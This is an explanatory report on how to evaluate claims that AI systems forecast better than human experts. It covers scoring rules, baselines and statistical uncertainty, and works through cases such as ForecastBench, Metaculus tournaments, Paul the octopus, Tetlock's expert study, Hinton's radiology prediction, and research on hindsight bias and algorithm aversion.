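# Judging claims that an AI system outperforms human experts

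## What a claim that AI beats experts has to specify

In forecasting research, a forecast is a probability assigned to an event that will either happen or not, such as a 70% chance that a bill passes by June. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tested whether large language models, the AI systems behind products like ChatGPT and Claude, can forecast as well as people. Much of this work compares the models with superforecasters, people whom researchers select for top accuracy in scored forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran such tournaments in the 2010s.

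In early July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander judged in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the best bots were about level with the best humans and that the bots were gaining. Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, responded with *Not So Fast*.

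The three posts conflict less than their titles do. Alexander was writing mostly about specialised bots in open tournaments and betting markets. The institute compared AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters had made once, in 2024. Good Judgment was defending superforecasters who work in teams and revise their numbers as news comes in. "AI outperforms experts" could be true of one of these comparisons and false of another, so anyone who makes the claim has to specify six things: the set of cases, the experts, the information and time that each side had, the score, the baseline and the uncertainty. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment gives a similar list for a proper contest. He asks for the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules for both sides, and enough questions for a meaningful result. He leaves out the baseline,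 which also matters a good deal.

### The score

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. If the events that a forecaster puts at 0.8 do happen eight times in ten, the average score on them is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Always saying 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a person could average 0.25 without knowing anything. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

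Counting how often a forecaster is right ignores how accurate their probabilities are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event whose true chance is 60%. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. Both predict that it will happen, so both are right 60% of the time, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40. Alice's forecast is perfect, yet her score is barely better than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50%. When an event is close to a coin flip, even the most skilled forecaster can't expect to score much below 0.25.

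A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is useful but limited. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a builder decide whether to pour concrete tomorrow.

The choice among these measures can decide who wins. Yang and colleagues tested language models on 1,367 events from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 80 cents therefore implies a probability of about 80%, and the researchers compared the models' forecasts with these prices. Llama 4 Scout was better calibrated than the market, with an average calibration error of 0.060 against 0.069, but its Brier score was clearly worse, at 0.219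 against 0.187. GPT-5 had the best Brier score of the models and roughly matched the market at 0.184, but a simple strategy of betting on its probabilities returned only about 94 cents per dollar bet.

### The cases and the experts

A headline figure such as "85% of questions right" means little by itself because, as Alexander points out, anyone can get 100% on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The kind of question matters as well as its difficulty. ForecastBench uses dataset questions, which software generates from standard data series such as share prices and interest rates, and market questions, which come from public forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. In April 2026, a Google DeepMind model ranked above the superforecasters' median on the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard, which counted only dataset questions. The superforecasters ranked first on the main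 leaderboard, which counted both kinds. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* compares the two leaderboards. The company has an obvious interest in favoring the main one, but the rankings were public, and they could support a claim that AI had beaten the superforecasters or a claim that it had not.

Some writers include the limit in the claim. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top humans at "traditional forecasting questions", and he listed other kinds as still open, such as what would follow if a given party won an election.

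"Experts" is at least as vague. It can mean one person, the median of a group whose members never confer, or a team that argues and then revises. The median is the middle forecast when all are put in order, and it tends to do better than most of the individuals behind it because their separate mistakes partly cancel. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that hires people with strong scored records as "Pro forecasters", ran a tournament in spring 2026 in which ten Pros and a large field of bots shared 99 questions. Nine of the ten Pros had a higher total score than every bot. Metaculus then combined the ten Pros into one team and ten leading bots into another. It chose the bots by their results on separate questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the selection. The Pro team scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily have been chance. It is therefore accurate to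 say both that nearly every expert beat every bot and that the experts and bots were too close to call. Metaculus puts more weight on the team result, which is reasonable because ranking many individuals makes it more likely that some are misplaced by chance.

A claim should also specify whether the experts worked alone or in a team whose members could talk to each other. Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters on ForecastBench worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, and it cites randomized trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. If that is right, matching the median of forecasters who worked alone doesn't show how the AI systems would do against a team. But Hatch says nobody has run that contest on the hard geopolitical and policy questions his company cares about most, so the evidence doesn't support a confident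 claim that the team would win either.

Experts' titles need care because similar ones may not be interchangeable. Hatch insists that Metaculus Pros are not Superforecasters, a term his company has trademarked and for which it considers only people who have answered at least 100 questions on its public site. Readers can't tell who was tested unless the people running the test describe the participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, includes a requirement that would also suit other fields. Developers should state how many humans they tested, what qualifications those people had, how they were recruited, and any important difference between the humans' test and the AI's.

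### Information and time

Forecasts usually get easier as the event approaches, so it matters when each side has to answer. Yang and colleagues grouped the models' forecasts by how long before the outcome they were made. Far in advance, several leading models had lower (better) Brier scores than the market price. Close to the outcome, the market did better because traders took in breaking news faster than the models did. The models may therefore win if the deadline is a week before the outcome, but the traders will probably win if it is a few hours before. Yang and colleagues excluded all forecasts from the last three hours because they judged that these measured access to news more than reasoning.

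The information each side can see while it works has an effect of similar size. The organisers of ForecastBench run some of their own models twice on identical market questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, compares the two runs on ForecastBench's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Adding that one number made models that seemed to know almost nothing about the events seem like respectable forecasters. Submitting the market price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some referred to them in their written reasoning.

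Organisers can also accidentally give a model human forecasts. Many test questions come from public platforms where people have been posting probabilities for months, and those pages may be in the model's training data or turn up in its searches. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that finding AI equal to humans may then be circular, since the model could have copied the people it is being compared with.

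### The baseline

A baseline is a simple reference forecast that any skilled forecaster should beat. The most basic one is the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. Suppose one bill in ten becomes law. Someone who knows only that, and says 10% for every bill, will average a Brier score of 0.09 (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01). An AI system that scores 0.08 on the same bills does far better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time, but its error is only 11% smaller than the base-rate forecaster's, a percentage called the skill score. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which covers 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, reports a base-rate forecast for each group of questions next to the models' scores.

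Market prices are usually a much tougher baseline, but a claim to beat them has to specify the date of the prices. The price that ForecastBench shows to forecasters is ten days old by the date their answers are due. On about 3,200 questions with known outcomes, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.084 for the older price and 0.077 for the price on the due date. A forecaster who scored 0.080 on those questions would have beaten the older price but lost to the newer one.

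### The uncertainty

An average over a limited number of questions depends partly on luck. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the average, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. If the interval for the average difference between the AI and the experts contains zero, the data cannot show which is better.

Metaculus's head-to-head score is zero when the bot team and the Pro team forecast equally well and negative when the Pros do better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41, and −1.25 in spring 2026, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. "The Pros beat the bots" describes both results, but only the 2025 evidence established that the Pros were the better forecasters. As Metaculus notes, the spring result doesn't prove a tie either, because the interval includes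 a modest lead for either side. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest round the Pros led by only 0.26 points a question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 93% of the time.

Detecting a small difference between good forecasters takes many questions, whichever side leads, because the width of an interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. If the spread of scores in the spring tournament stayed the same, it would take roughly 830 shared questions, instead of 99, for the interval around a lead of 1.25 points to exclude zero.

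### Kinds of evidence, from informal to controlled

The evidence offered in this dispute varies mainly in how many of the six items were fixed before the outcomes were known. In a success story, such as a founder's account of a bot that made a fortune on a betting market, almost none of them were. The teller picks the case afterwards, and founders whose bots lost money have no reason to mention it. Experiments on memory and judgment belong next to such stories, because they examine how people come to feel that an adviser is usually right when nobody has kept score. Formal scoring rules come next, along with hurricane forecasting, the field that has used them longest, where meteorologists score AI models and official forecasters on the same storms.

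In live tournaments on politics and economics, researchers collect forecasts on open questions, wait for the outcomes, and score the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues call this method the gold standard, but they note that the wait can last months or years. Many researchers therefore use backtests, testing a system on events that have already happened while trying to keep the outcomes from it. Benchmarks such as ForecastBench ask AI systems live questions but rely on human forecasts from an earlier date. In medicine, researchers can go further and randomly assign patients to care with or without an AI system.

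This report covers the kinds of evidence roughly from loosest to most controlled, because each control answers a doubt that looser evidence leaves open. It is easier to see why a tournament organiser hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, or publishes every entrant's score, after seeing what happens without these controls. The order is only a rough ranking of trustworthiness, since a careful backtest on thousands of questions can be stronger evidence than a live contest on fifty.

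## Success stories and predictions nobody scored

People who argue that AI beats experts often begin with a success story, such as a bot that made a fortune. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, helps show how much weight such a story deserves. Once we hear the story, the odds that the system has real skill equal the odds before we heard it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the chance of hearing the story if the system has skill, divided by the chance of hearing it if the system has none. If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the story should change nobody's mind, however impressive it sounds. The chance of hearing a story can be much higher than the chance of the event in it, because people pass on remarkable events and ignore the rest.

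### Paul the octopus

In 2010, keepers at an aquarium in Oberhausen, Germany, used an octopus named Paul to predict football matches. Before each match, they lowered two boxes into his tank, each with a mussel inside and one team's flag on the outside, and treated the box he entered as his forecast. Paul correctly picked the winners of all seven of Germany's World Cup matches and of the final.

Spiegelhalter (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, calculated how much Paul the octopus's eight correct match predictions should change a reader's beliefs. An octopus that guesses has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right, (½)⁸, and one with perfect foresight is certain to, so the likelihood ratio is 256. A reader who generously gave Paul a 1% chance of being psychic at first (odds of 1 to 99) should now hold odds of 256 to 99, a probability of 72%.

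That calculation ignores all the other animals. Porcupines, guinea pigs and a Singaporean parakeet called Mani were also making predictions, and Paul became internationally famous only after getting four matches right. If 20 animals were guessing at random, as Spiegelhalter supposes, the chance that at least one gets its first four matches right is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or 72%. The first four matches are therefore almost no evidence about Paul, since some animal would probably have become famous anyway. Only the last four count, and they give a ratio of 16, which puts the generous reader's probability at about 14%.

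Perfect foresight is also the wrong hypothesis to compare with guessing. Paul, or possibly a look-alike, picked Germany in all six of its matches at the 2008 European Championship and was wrong about two. If he was right 70% of the time, the ratio for the last four matches would be only 3.8 (0.7⁴ divided by 0.5⁴). Real forecasting skill is usually about this modest, so a short run of correct predictions is only weak evidence of it.

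A success story can arise without skill through mistakes and biases as well as luck. Sky HISTORY credits an elephant called Nelly, in a north German safari park, with 30 correct predictions out of 33. The chance of doing that well by coin flips is about 1 in 1.4 million, so luck is a very unlikely explanation even if a few dozen other animals were also making predictions. Most people would sooner suspect a miscount, or that Nelly favoured a team that won a lot, than believe she could see the future. When luck is this improbable, a success story without skill behind it is almost certainly due to mistakes or biases.

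### The $35 that became $2 million

At a prediction market conference in 2026, the founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, a 57,000-fold gain. Later in his article, Alexander gives the gain as "100,000x", which would have produced $3.5 million. Agarwal (2026), an investor in the founder's company, Preseen, writes in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* that Theo Summer turned $35 into roughly $1.9 million before the company existed.

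If every price on Kalshi was fair and Summer had no edge, his chance of turning $35 into $2 million by luck was at most 1 in 57,000. Each bet would gain nothing on average, so whichever bets he chose, his average final balance would be $35, or less after fees. Because a balance can't fall below zero, any greater chance of ending with $2 million would push that average above $35. A gambler could come close to the limit by staking everything on a contract with even odds sixteen times in a row, which would turn $35 into about $2.3 million once in 65,536 attempts on average.

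Pure luck at fair prices is a weak explanation of the Kalshi winnings. For an even chance of one such winner, about 40,000 people would have to try something this reckless. Kalshi may have that many customers, but most of them surely bet more cautiously, and far fewer must have been building forecasting bots as well. (Counting only the bot builders isn't quite right, because a lucky gambler might start a forecasting company after winning.) Summer's software has also done well in tournaments scored by other people. Agarwal reports that it came first of 164 entrants in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 and third of 1,283 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, although Alexander found it around 40th partway through the summer cup.

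The other explanations are harder to dismiss, because neither Alexander nor Agarwal describes an audit of the account. If Summer had added $20,000 along the way, the gain would be about 100-fold, and the chance of getting it by luck would be at most 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 57,000. That chance would also be higher if there were other accounts that lost money. It is unclear how much the AI contributed, since Alexander heard that the AI made the money and Agarwal credits Summer.

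Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 in 100 founders with a real edge would have a story this good, and that 1 in 1,000 founders without an edge would tell one anyway, by exaggerating or leaving out deposits. The likelihood ratio is then about 10, whether the odds against luck are 57,000 to 1 or a billion to 1. Account statements would therefore strengthen the founder's case more than a larger fortune would.

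Alexander says he believes the founder, and also another founder who reported beating the stock market by 25%. His prior odds were high because people who extrapolate AI progress had long expected AIs to pass the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. A reader with lower prior odds needs stronger evidence from the story itself.

Even a fully audited gain would show only that the AI's probabilities were more accurate than the market prices it bet against. Suppose a bot can find contracts that cost 50 cents and have a 60% chance of paying $1. If it stakes a fifth of its money on each one, the fraction that maximises long-run growth, its balance typically grows by about 2% per bet. After roughly 540 bets, or 18 a week for seven months, it has multiplied its money 57,000 times. This calculation is idealised, because a fifth of the balance would eventually be hundreds of thousands of dollars,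 far more than a small market can absorb. A real bot would have to spread its money over many more bets. It would need a steady supply of mispriced contracts, but not extraordinary judgment.

Alexander gives a similar explanation for how bots can make a lot of money without soundly beating top humans. A skilled person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to decide how to bet, and can then put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A bot can do this in hundreds of markets a week. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could repeat his success, the founder said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and his AI had already taken it. Alexander also suspects that the best human forecasters beat the stock market. If so, a bot that only matches top experts would be about as likely to succeed on Kalshi as one that surpasses them.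 The Kalshi story is good evidence of some skill but very weak evidence that AI outperforms experts.

### The experts' success stories

The case for the experts also includes success stories. Good Judgment describes two in its reply to the claim of parity. In September 2025, its superforecasters kept their forecast of a US Federal Reserve interest rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system fell below 90%. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders in futures (contracts whose prices imply a probability for each rate decision) shifted towards expecting the Fed to stop raising rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecast and were right.

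The September call is much weaker evidence than it seems. The cut was certain if the superforecasters' 100% was the correct probability, and 92% likely if a market price of 92% was correct, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.92, or 1.09. It would take about 36 such calls in a row to reach a ratio of 20, and the Fed normally makes eight scheduled decisions a year. Fed decisions are also easy to predict just before the meeting. Fortune (2026) reports a working paper which found that, from 2022 to June 2025, the outcome Kalshi traders thought most likely on the day before each Fed meeting always happened. The bank-collapse example is more impressive, because the superforecasters disagreed with the market when it was moving fast, but Good Judgment gives no probabilities for it, so nobody can calculate a ratio.

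Good Judgment chose both examples after it knew the outcomes. Scoring every central bank decision would be a fairer test, and the company's own data scientist, Karvetski, has done something close to that. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks. Both gave probabilities that each bank would raise, hold or cut its rate. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.102 and Polymarket's was 0.126, which is a skill score of 19% with the market as the baseline. Across 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters did better on 76% of days.

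The large number of days is a little misleading, because forecasts for one meeting on successive days are nearly the same and share one outcome. The effective sample size is closer to 25 than to 1,756. Karvetski gives no confidence interval. He says that he included every day on which both sides had a forecast, but Polymarket had none for some meetings, including the Fed's in spring 2024.

The superforecasters also lead in other counts, by different margins. The Financial Times, as quoted in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, found them 30% more accurate than futures on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025. In December 2025, Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* (2025) predicted that they would finish the year about twice as accurate as futures and Polymarket if the Fed cut rates that week. The margin appears to depend on which meetings, years and rivals are counted, but the superforecasters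 lead in every version. Their two success stories seem representative of a good record. However, that record is against markets, and none of these counts includes an AI system. The Financial Times did test one on past Fed decisions, and it roughly matched the market.

According to the copy of Wikipedia's article hosted on Kris Yotam's wiki, The Economist wrote that all eight of the superforecasters' forecasts for 2023 were correct, including ones on economic growth and on elections in Nigeria and Turkey. Paul's eight out of eight was a 1 in 256 event, but the superforecasters' questions weren't coin flips. If the favourite had an 80% chance on each question, anyone who picked the favourites would get all eight right about 17% of the time.

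The tournament that made the superforecasters famous provides better evidence that they are more than lucky. Each year, the Good Judgment Project put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. This selects for luck as well as skill, and one of the experts the researchers consulted predicted that the "lucky 'supers'" would soon fall back towards the average. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that they did not fall back from one year to the next. Their second-year forecasts were a test made after they had been singled out, like Paul's last four matches, but with far more questions. A bot's owner could offer the same kind of evidence by naming the bot first and counting only its later results.

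### Words in place of probabilities

Many predictions can't be checked the way a prediction about the Fed can, because they lack a probability, a deadline or resolution criteria (the written rules that decide whether the event happened).

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, learned in 1951 how differently people can read a forecast that gives no probability. His office had helped to write a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint report by the US intelligence agencies, which called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant,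 and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

No attack came in 1951. A forecast of 20% would have earned a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 80% a score of 0.64 (lower is better), so whether the sentence was a good forecast depended on which board member a reader asked. If the attack had come, the scores would have been reversed, and someone on the board could still have said that the estimate was right.

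Kent and a colleague drew up a scale that gave expressions of probability numerical meanings. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10. Some analysts liked the scale, but others laughed at it, and those Kent called the "poets" objected that it gave language a false precision. He conceded that many readers would miss a careful writer's exact meaning anyway, and he gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt the scale. A survey of analysts reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found that they generally agreed on the meaning of "probable" and its close equivalents but disagreed widely about many other expressions. Forecasts that use "probable" consistently can therefore be more or less scored, but those that use "may well" or "a real possibility" cannot.

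Tetlock and colleagues describe how forecasters explain away a failed prediction, even one that seemed clear. They can say that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. Both replies are sometimes true, but the second can never be proven wrong without a deadline.

### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who later co-led the Good Judgment Project, tested experts by having them put numbers on their predictions. Tetlock says in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that the study ran from 1984 to 2003 and collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reports the results.

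In Tetlock's study, as Collins describes it in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question offered three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert spread ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. Besides calibration, Tetlock scored discrimination, which is how well the expert assigned high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what didn't. He compared the experts with a "chimp" that gave every outcome a one-third probability, a group of Berkeley undergraduates, simple rules that predicted more of the same, and statistical models fitted to past data.

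*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did only slightly better than the chimp and slightly worse than the simple rules. The statistical models beat everyone. The experts did clearly beat the undergraduates, which popular accounts of the book tend to leave out. The experts forecast no better in their own specialities than outside them, and those with the highest media profiles did worse than their lesser-known colleagues. They were also overconfident. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, the later book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, about 15% of the events that the experts thought had little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not.

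Decades ago, a rule that simply predicted more of the same could forecast better than the average political expert. An AI system that beats the average political expert may therefore be no better than that rule.

Some of the study's limits count in the experts' favour. Tetlock had to promise professionals anonymity to get them to take part, so they had little to lose from a careless answer. He and his colleagues later acknowledged that he hadn't designed the study to bring out their best. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2005), objected that Tetlock deliberately left out questions that experts would find too easy. On his reading, the study shows that experts are overconfident about disputed matters but provides little evidence about the many things on which they agree. Caplan is right about how Tetlock chose the questions, but that selection also made the task harder for the simple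 rules, which still beat the experts.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, made a prediction that did have a date. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended in late 2026.

Joshua Gans, an economist who was at the conference, separates the prediction that AI would take over reading scans from the prescription that medical schools should stop training people to read them. The prescription turned out badly. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active US radiologists rose by about 10% in ten years. Recruiters listed 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026, and average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.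 In Minnesota, the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% to 400 between 2016 and 2025, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

Employment figures don't show whether the prediction was right, though. Gans notes that diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Radiologists could therefore have kept their jobs even if AI had become better than them at reading every scan. AI hadn't reached that level by the five-year mark or by 2025, when, according to Gans, most radiology models still detected a single condition in one type of image. On Kent's scale, "completely obvious" must mean at least 93%, and a failed forecast at 93% has a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible.

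The ten-year version is harder to score because Hinton never specified which scans, which radiologists or what measure of "better" he had in mind. Years later, two commenters in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* were still arguing about what he had predicted. One proposed testing whether deep learning could replace radiologists completely by November 2026, legal requirements aside. The other replied that much of radiology consists of image-guided operations, which are far harder to automate.

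Hinton narrowed the claim in May 2025. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the New York Times he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Claiming to be wrong only about timing is one of the two escapes that Tetlock and colleagues describe. His prediction may still come true, but his 2016 argument for no longer training radiologists depended on the timing.

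Hinton's critics can be loose with the outcome too. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Patrick O'Donnell and Jones, 2026), a Fortune commentary published ten years after his prediction, sets his advice beside a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technicians operate the scanners, and Hinton had said nothing about them. His failed prediction is also a single case that people chose because it failed, so it is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, just as one bot's fortune is weak evidence about AI forecasters.

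### When an AI advisor says "likely"

AI advisors often make predictions that nobody can score. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord will sell the building, and it replies that a sale is likely in the near future. If the landlord sells three years later, she can count the answer as a hit or a miss. Suppose someone collected a hundred such answers, and 55 of the events happened. The chatbot would seem overconfident to a reader who takes "likely" to mean 75%, but not to one who takes it to mean more likely than not. In practice nobody collects the answers, and since people tend to remember the hits, the tenant may post a screenshot if the sale goes through and will probably forget the answer if it doesn't.

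To make a prediction scorable, an evaluator can ask for a probability, a date and a source that will settle the question, and current AI systems can provide all three. Alexander suggests asking the model to rewrite a vague question as a proper forecasting question before it answers. But Agarwal, who has invested in such a system, says its probabilities are meaningless unless they prove calibrated across hundreds of resolved questions.

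Alexander asked a forecasting AI from the company FutureSearch for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could easily share the same mistake. The forecasts may never be scored, even though they have probabilities and a deadline, because the United States doesn't routinely count colds across its whole population, according to FutureSearch's AI.

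## Experiments on how people remember and judge forecasts

When nobody scores an adviser's forecasts, people have to judge the adviser from memory. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how reliable that memory is. The best-known distortion they have found is hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it seemed beforehand.

### Remembering one's own forecasts

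In 1972, shortly before President Nixon's visit to China, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. They did the same before his visit to the Soviet Union that May. Some time after each trip, they asked the students, without warning, to reproduce their estimates as accurately as they could, and then to say which of the events had happened. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) compared the two sets of estimates for 116 students.

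After two weeks, 67% of the students remembered giving mostly higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did. Random mistakes would have produced a figure of about 50%. The bias was weaker for events they believed had not happened, where 57% remembered mostly lower probabilities than they had given, which could easily be chance.

Those percentages count people, but Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical remembered probabilities, which show roughly how far memories moved. A student who had said 30% typically remembered about 65% if the event happened and about 26% if it didn't. Ordinary forgetting can't explain that gap, because the original forecast was the same in both cases. If the event happened, the student's actual forecast had a poor Brier score of 0.49, but the remembered one would have scored 0.12.

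It can be correct to revise a probability after learning the outcome. For example, someone who draws a blue ball from an urn of unknown contents should raise their estimate of the share of blue balls. Fischhoff and Beyth avoided mistaking reasonable revisions for errors by asking the students what they had said before the trip, a question with a right answer.

Later research suggests that hindsight bias is common but usually modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). At that size, a random person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than a random person who doesn't about 61% of the time. In an earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight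 bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. They called the effect small and noted that general-knowledge questions, which researchers often use for convenience, can produce unusually large effects.

Even a small memory bias can matter when people compare themselves with an AI system, because it does not cancel out over many forecasts as random errors do. Suppose an analyst privately gave an event a 30% chance, an AI system gave it 50%, and it happened. Only the AI's forecast was recorded, and the analyst may remember hers as 65%. She would then sincerely believe that she beat the AI, although her Brier score was worse (0.49 against 0.25).

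### Excuses

Experts whose forecasts are on file can't misremember them as easily, but they can still explain away the ones that failed. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, studied how professional observers of world politics reacted to claims that history had nearly gone another way. They tended to accept such a claim when it let them say a failed forecast had almost come true, and to reject it when it threatened their preferred account of the past. Tetlock calls these the "I was almost right" and "I was not almost wrong" defences. Both were stronger among experts who liked simple, settled answers.

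His 2005 book also covers bad luck, along with the excuses of near misses and wrong timing, according to a chapter summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site.

A good forecaster will sometimes be unlucky, since an event given an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five. In 1998, Tetlock found that experts showed a bias by accepting explanations selectively. A developer who blames a bot's losses on bad luck should be equally willing to credit some of its wins to good luck.

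### Losing faith in an algorithm

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with a total of 2,367 people. In the first, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They used each applicant's test scores, work experience and other details to predict how the applicant would rank among classmates. A statistical model built from data on past students also predicted the rank from the same information.

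The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another made their own 15 forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay in ten new rounds, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

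The model did better in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in the task of ranking US states by airline passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both the model and a human make forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. They were still less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. This was also true when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts instead of their own.

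The effect varied in size. Seeing both sides had a correlation of 0.38 with rejecting the model in the first admissions experiment, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline experiments, where the model's lead was much larger. These correlations come from the paper's test statistics. In the smaller airline experiment, the effect among people who had seen the model win could have been due to chance, but it held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,036 people.

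Seeing the model make errors lowered people's confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale in the first experiment, but seeing themselves make larger errors barely changed their confidence in themselves. Unrealistic expectations probably contributed. People who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it actually got about 6 right. Participants also rated humans as better at learning from mistakes. Patients seem to believe something similar, since two studies covered in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review of trust in medical AI, found that patients thought a person could learn from past errors in a way that an AI system could not.

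### Preferring an algorithm's advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported what looks like the opposite result. In its first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received some advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), but half of the participants thought it came from an algorithm and half thought it came from other people. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way from their first guess towards the advice, and the others moved 30% (d = 0.42).

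Similar gaps appeared when people forecast the chart positions of songs and when they predicted whether a stranger would find someone attractive. The researchers also asked 119 academics, mostly recruited through a mailing list for specialists in judgment, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues used the same airline task and asked 403 people to choose between an algorithm and a person before seeing any forecasts. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, and when it was their own judgment, 66% did. Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model perform also leaned towards it or split about evenly. People seem to trust algorithms fairly well at first (somewhat less when the alternative is their own judgment)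 and then penalise them heavily for errors they would forgive in a person.

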